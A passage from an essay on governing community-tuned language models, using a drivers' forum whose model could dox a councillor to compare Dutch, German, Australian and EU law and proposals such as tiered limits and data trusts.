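None of these offences depends on who or what wrote the text, so "the AI wrote it" is no defence in itself. The Dutch law also applies before anything appears online, so someone who asks a chatbot for the councillor's address in order to frighten her may commit the offence by obtaining it. Under the German law, the maximum sentence is lower if the address was copied from a public website, but the act is still illegal.

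The laws differ most in how they treat carelessness. Suppose the member wanted only a rude reply and didn't notice the address in it. A Dutch prosecutor would have to prove a purpose that the member didn't have, and a German one would face a similar problem. An Australian court would ask how the post looked to reasonable people, though the prosecution would normally still have to show that the member was at least reckless.

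The volunteer and the administrator would be even harder to prosecute, unless they had built the tool for doxxing, as the developers on Soyjak.party did. EU data protection law may fill part of this gap, since it doesn't require an intention to harm. In Lindqvist (2003), the Court of Justice held that publishing people's details on an open web page isn't a purely personal activity. A complaint could get the post removed or lead to compensation, but only after people have seen the address.

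### Rules made by the community

The law permits a wide range of tuned models, so someone else must decide what a forum's model may do. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers of limits, none of which may override the one above it. The law rules out the worst uses, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits, so one developer might allow "anti-woke" jokes and another only centrist opinions. Users decide the rest, such as the style and reading level of the answers.

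Kirk and colleagues wrote mainly about models adapted to individuals, but they think many of the same risks and benefits apply to small communities. Their scheme works well for a company's chatbot because the company can enforce its limits on every user. It works less well for the drivers' forum, which runs its own copy and is itself the organisation in the middle tier. The people who want a hostile tool therefore also set the limits on its hostility.

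There is still a good case for letting communities govern their own models. The creative writers brought together by Guo and colleagues thought contributors should be able to reconsider their consent over time. They wanted contributors to be recognised, but gave payment less priority. They also looked for ways to keep control of a model without formally excluding people.

Guo and colleagues consider, among other structures, a data trust, whose trustee has a legal duty to represent the people who supplied the data. A forum organised this way would know whose posts its model had learned from, and its members could demand changes from people they know. Small models would also help. If a member decides to withdraw their posts, the model has to be trained again without them, which is practical for an adapter but not for a large model.

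But these protections are for contributors, and the councillor isn't one. A trustee for the drivers' archive would represent the drivers. The forum could get every contributor's consent, credit them all and hold fair votes on each new version, and still end up with a model that harasses her. The workshops provide little evidence about this problem because they recruited writers interested in more ethical models.

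Several of the image-model creators told Kang and colleagues that they put their own community's rules before the marketplace's, which is some evidence that the problem is real. The community rules mostly protected members from having their work copied or used without credit. The communities didn't strictly enforce bans on models that could cause explicit harm unless the harm affected a member directly.

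The same study shows how a community can protect outsiders. Members often tested one another's models, and one creator valued having about 50 people to look for errors. Another asked his community whether his pictures of Muslim women's hairstyles were religiously appropriate before he promoted the model more widely. Such review depends on members caring about the people concerned, or on the community including some of them.

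A forum that wanted to protect outsiders could let anyone named in a draft complain, and could authorise someone outside the forum to suspend the adapter. It could also give opponents a say by pooling feedback with the cyclists. A hostile forum has little reason to do any of this. If it runs the model on its own machine, no hosting site can switch the model off, and the councillor has to rely mainly on the courts.
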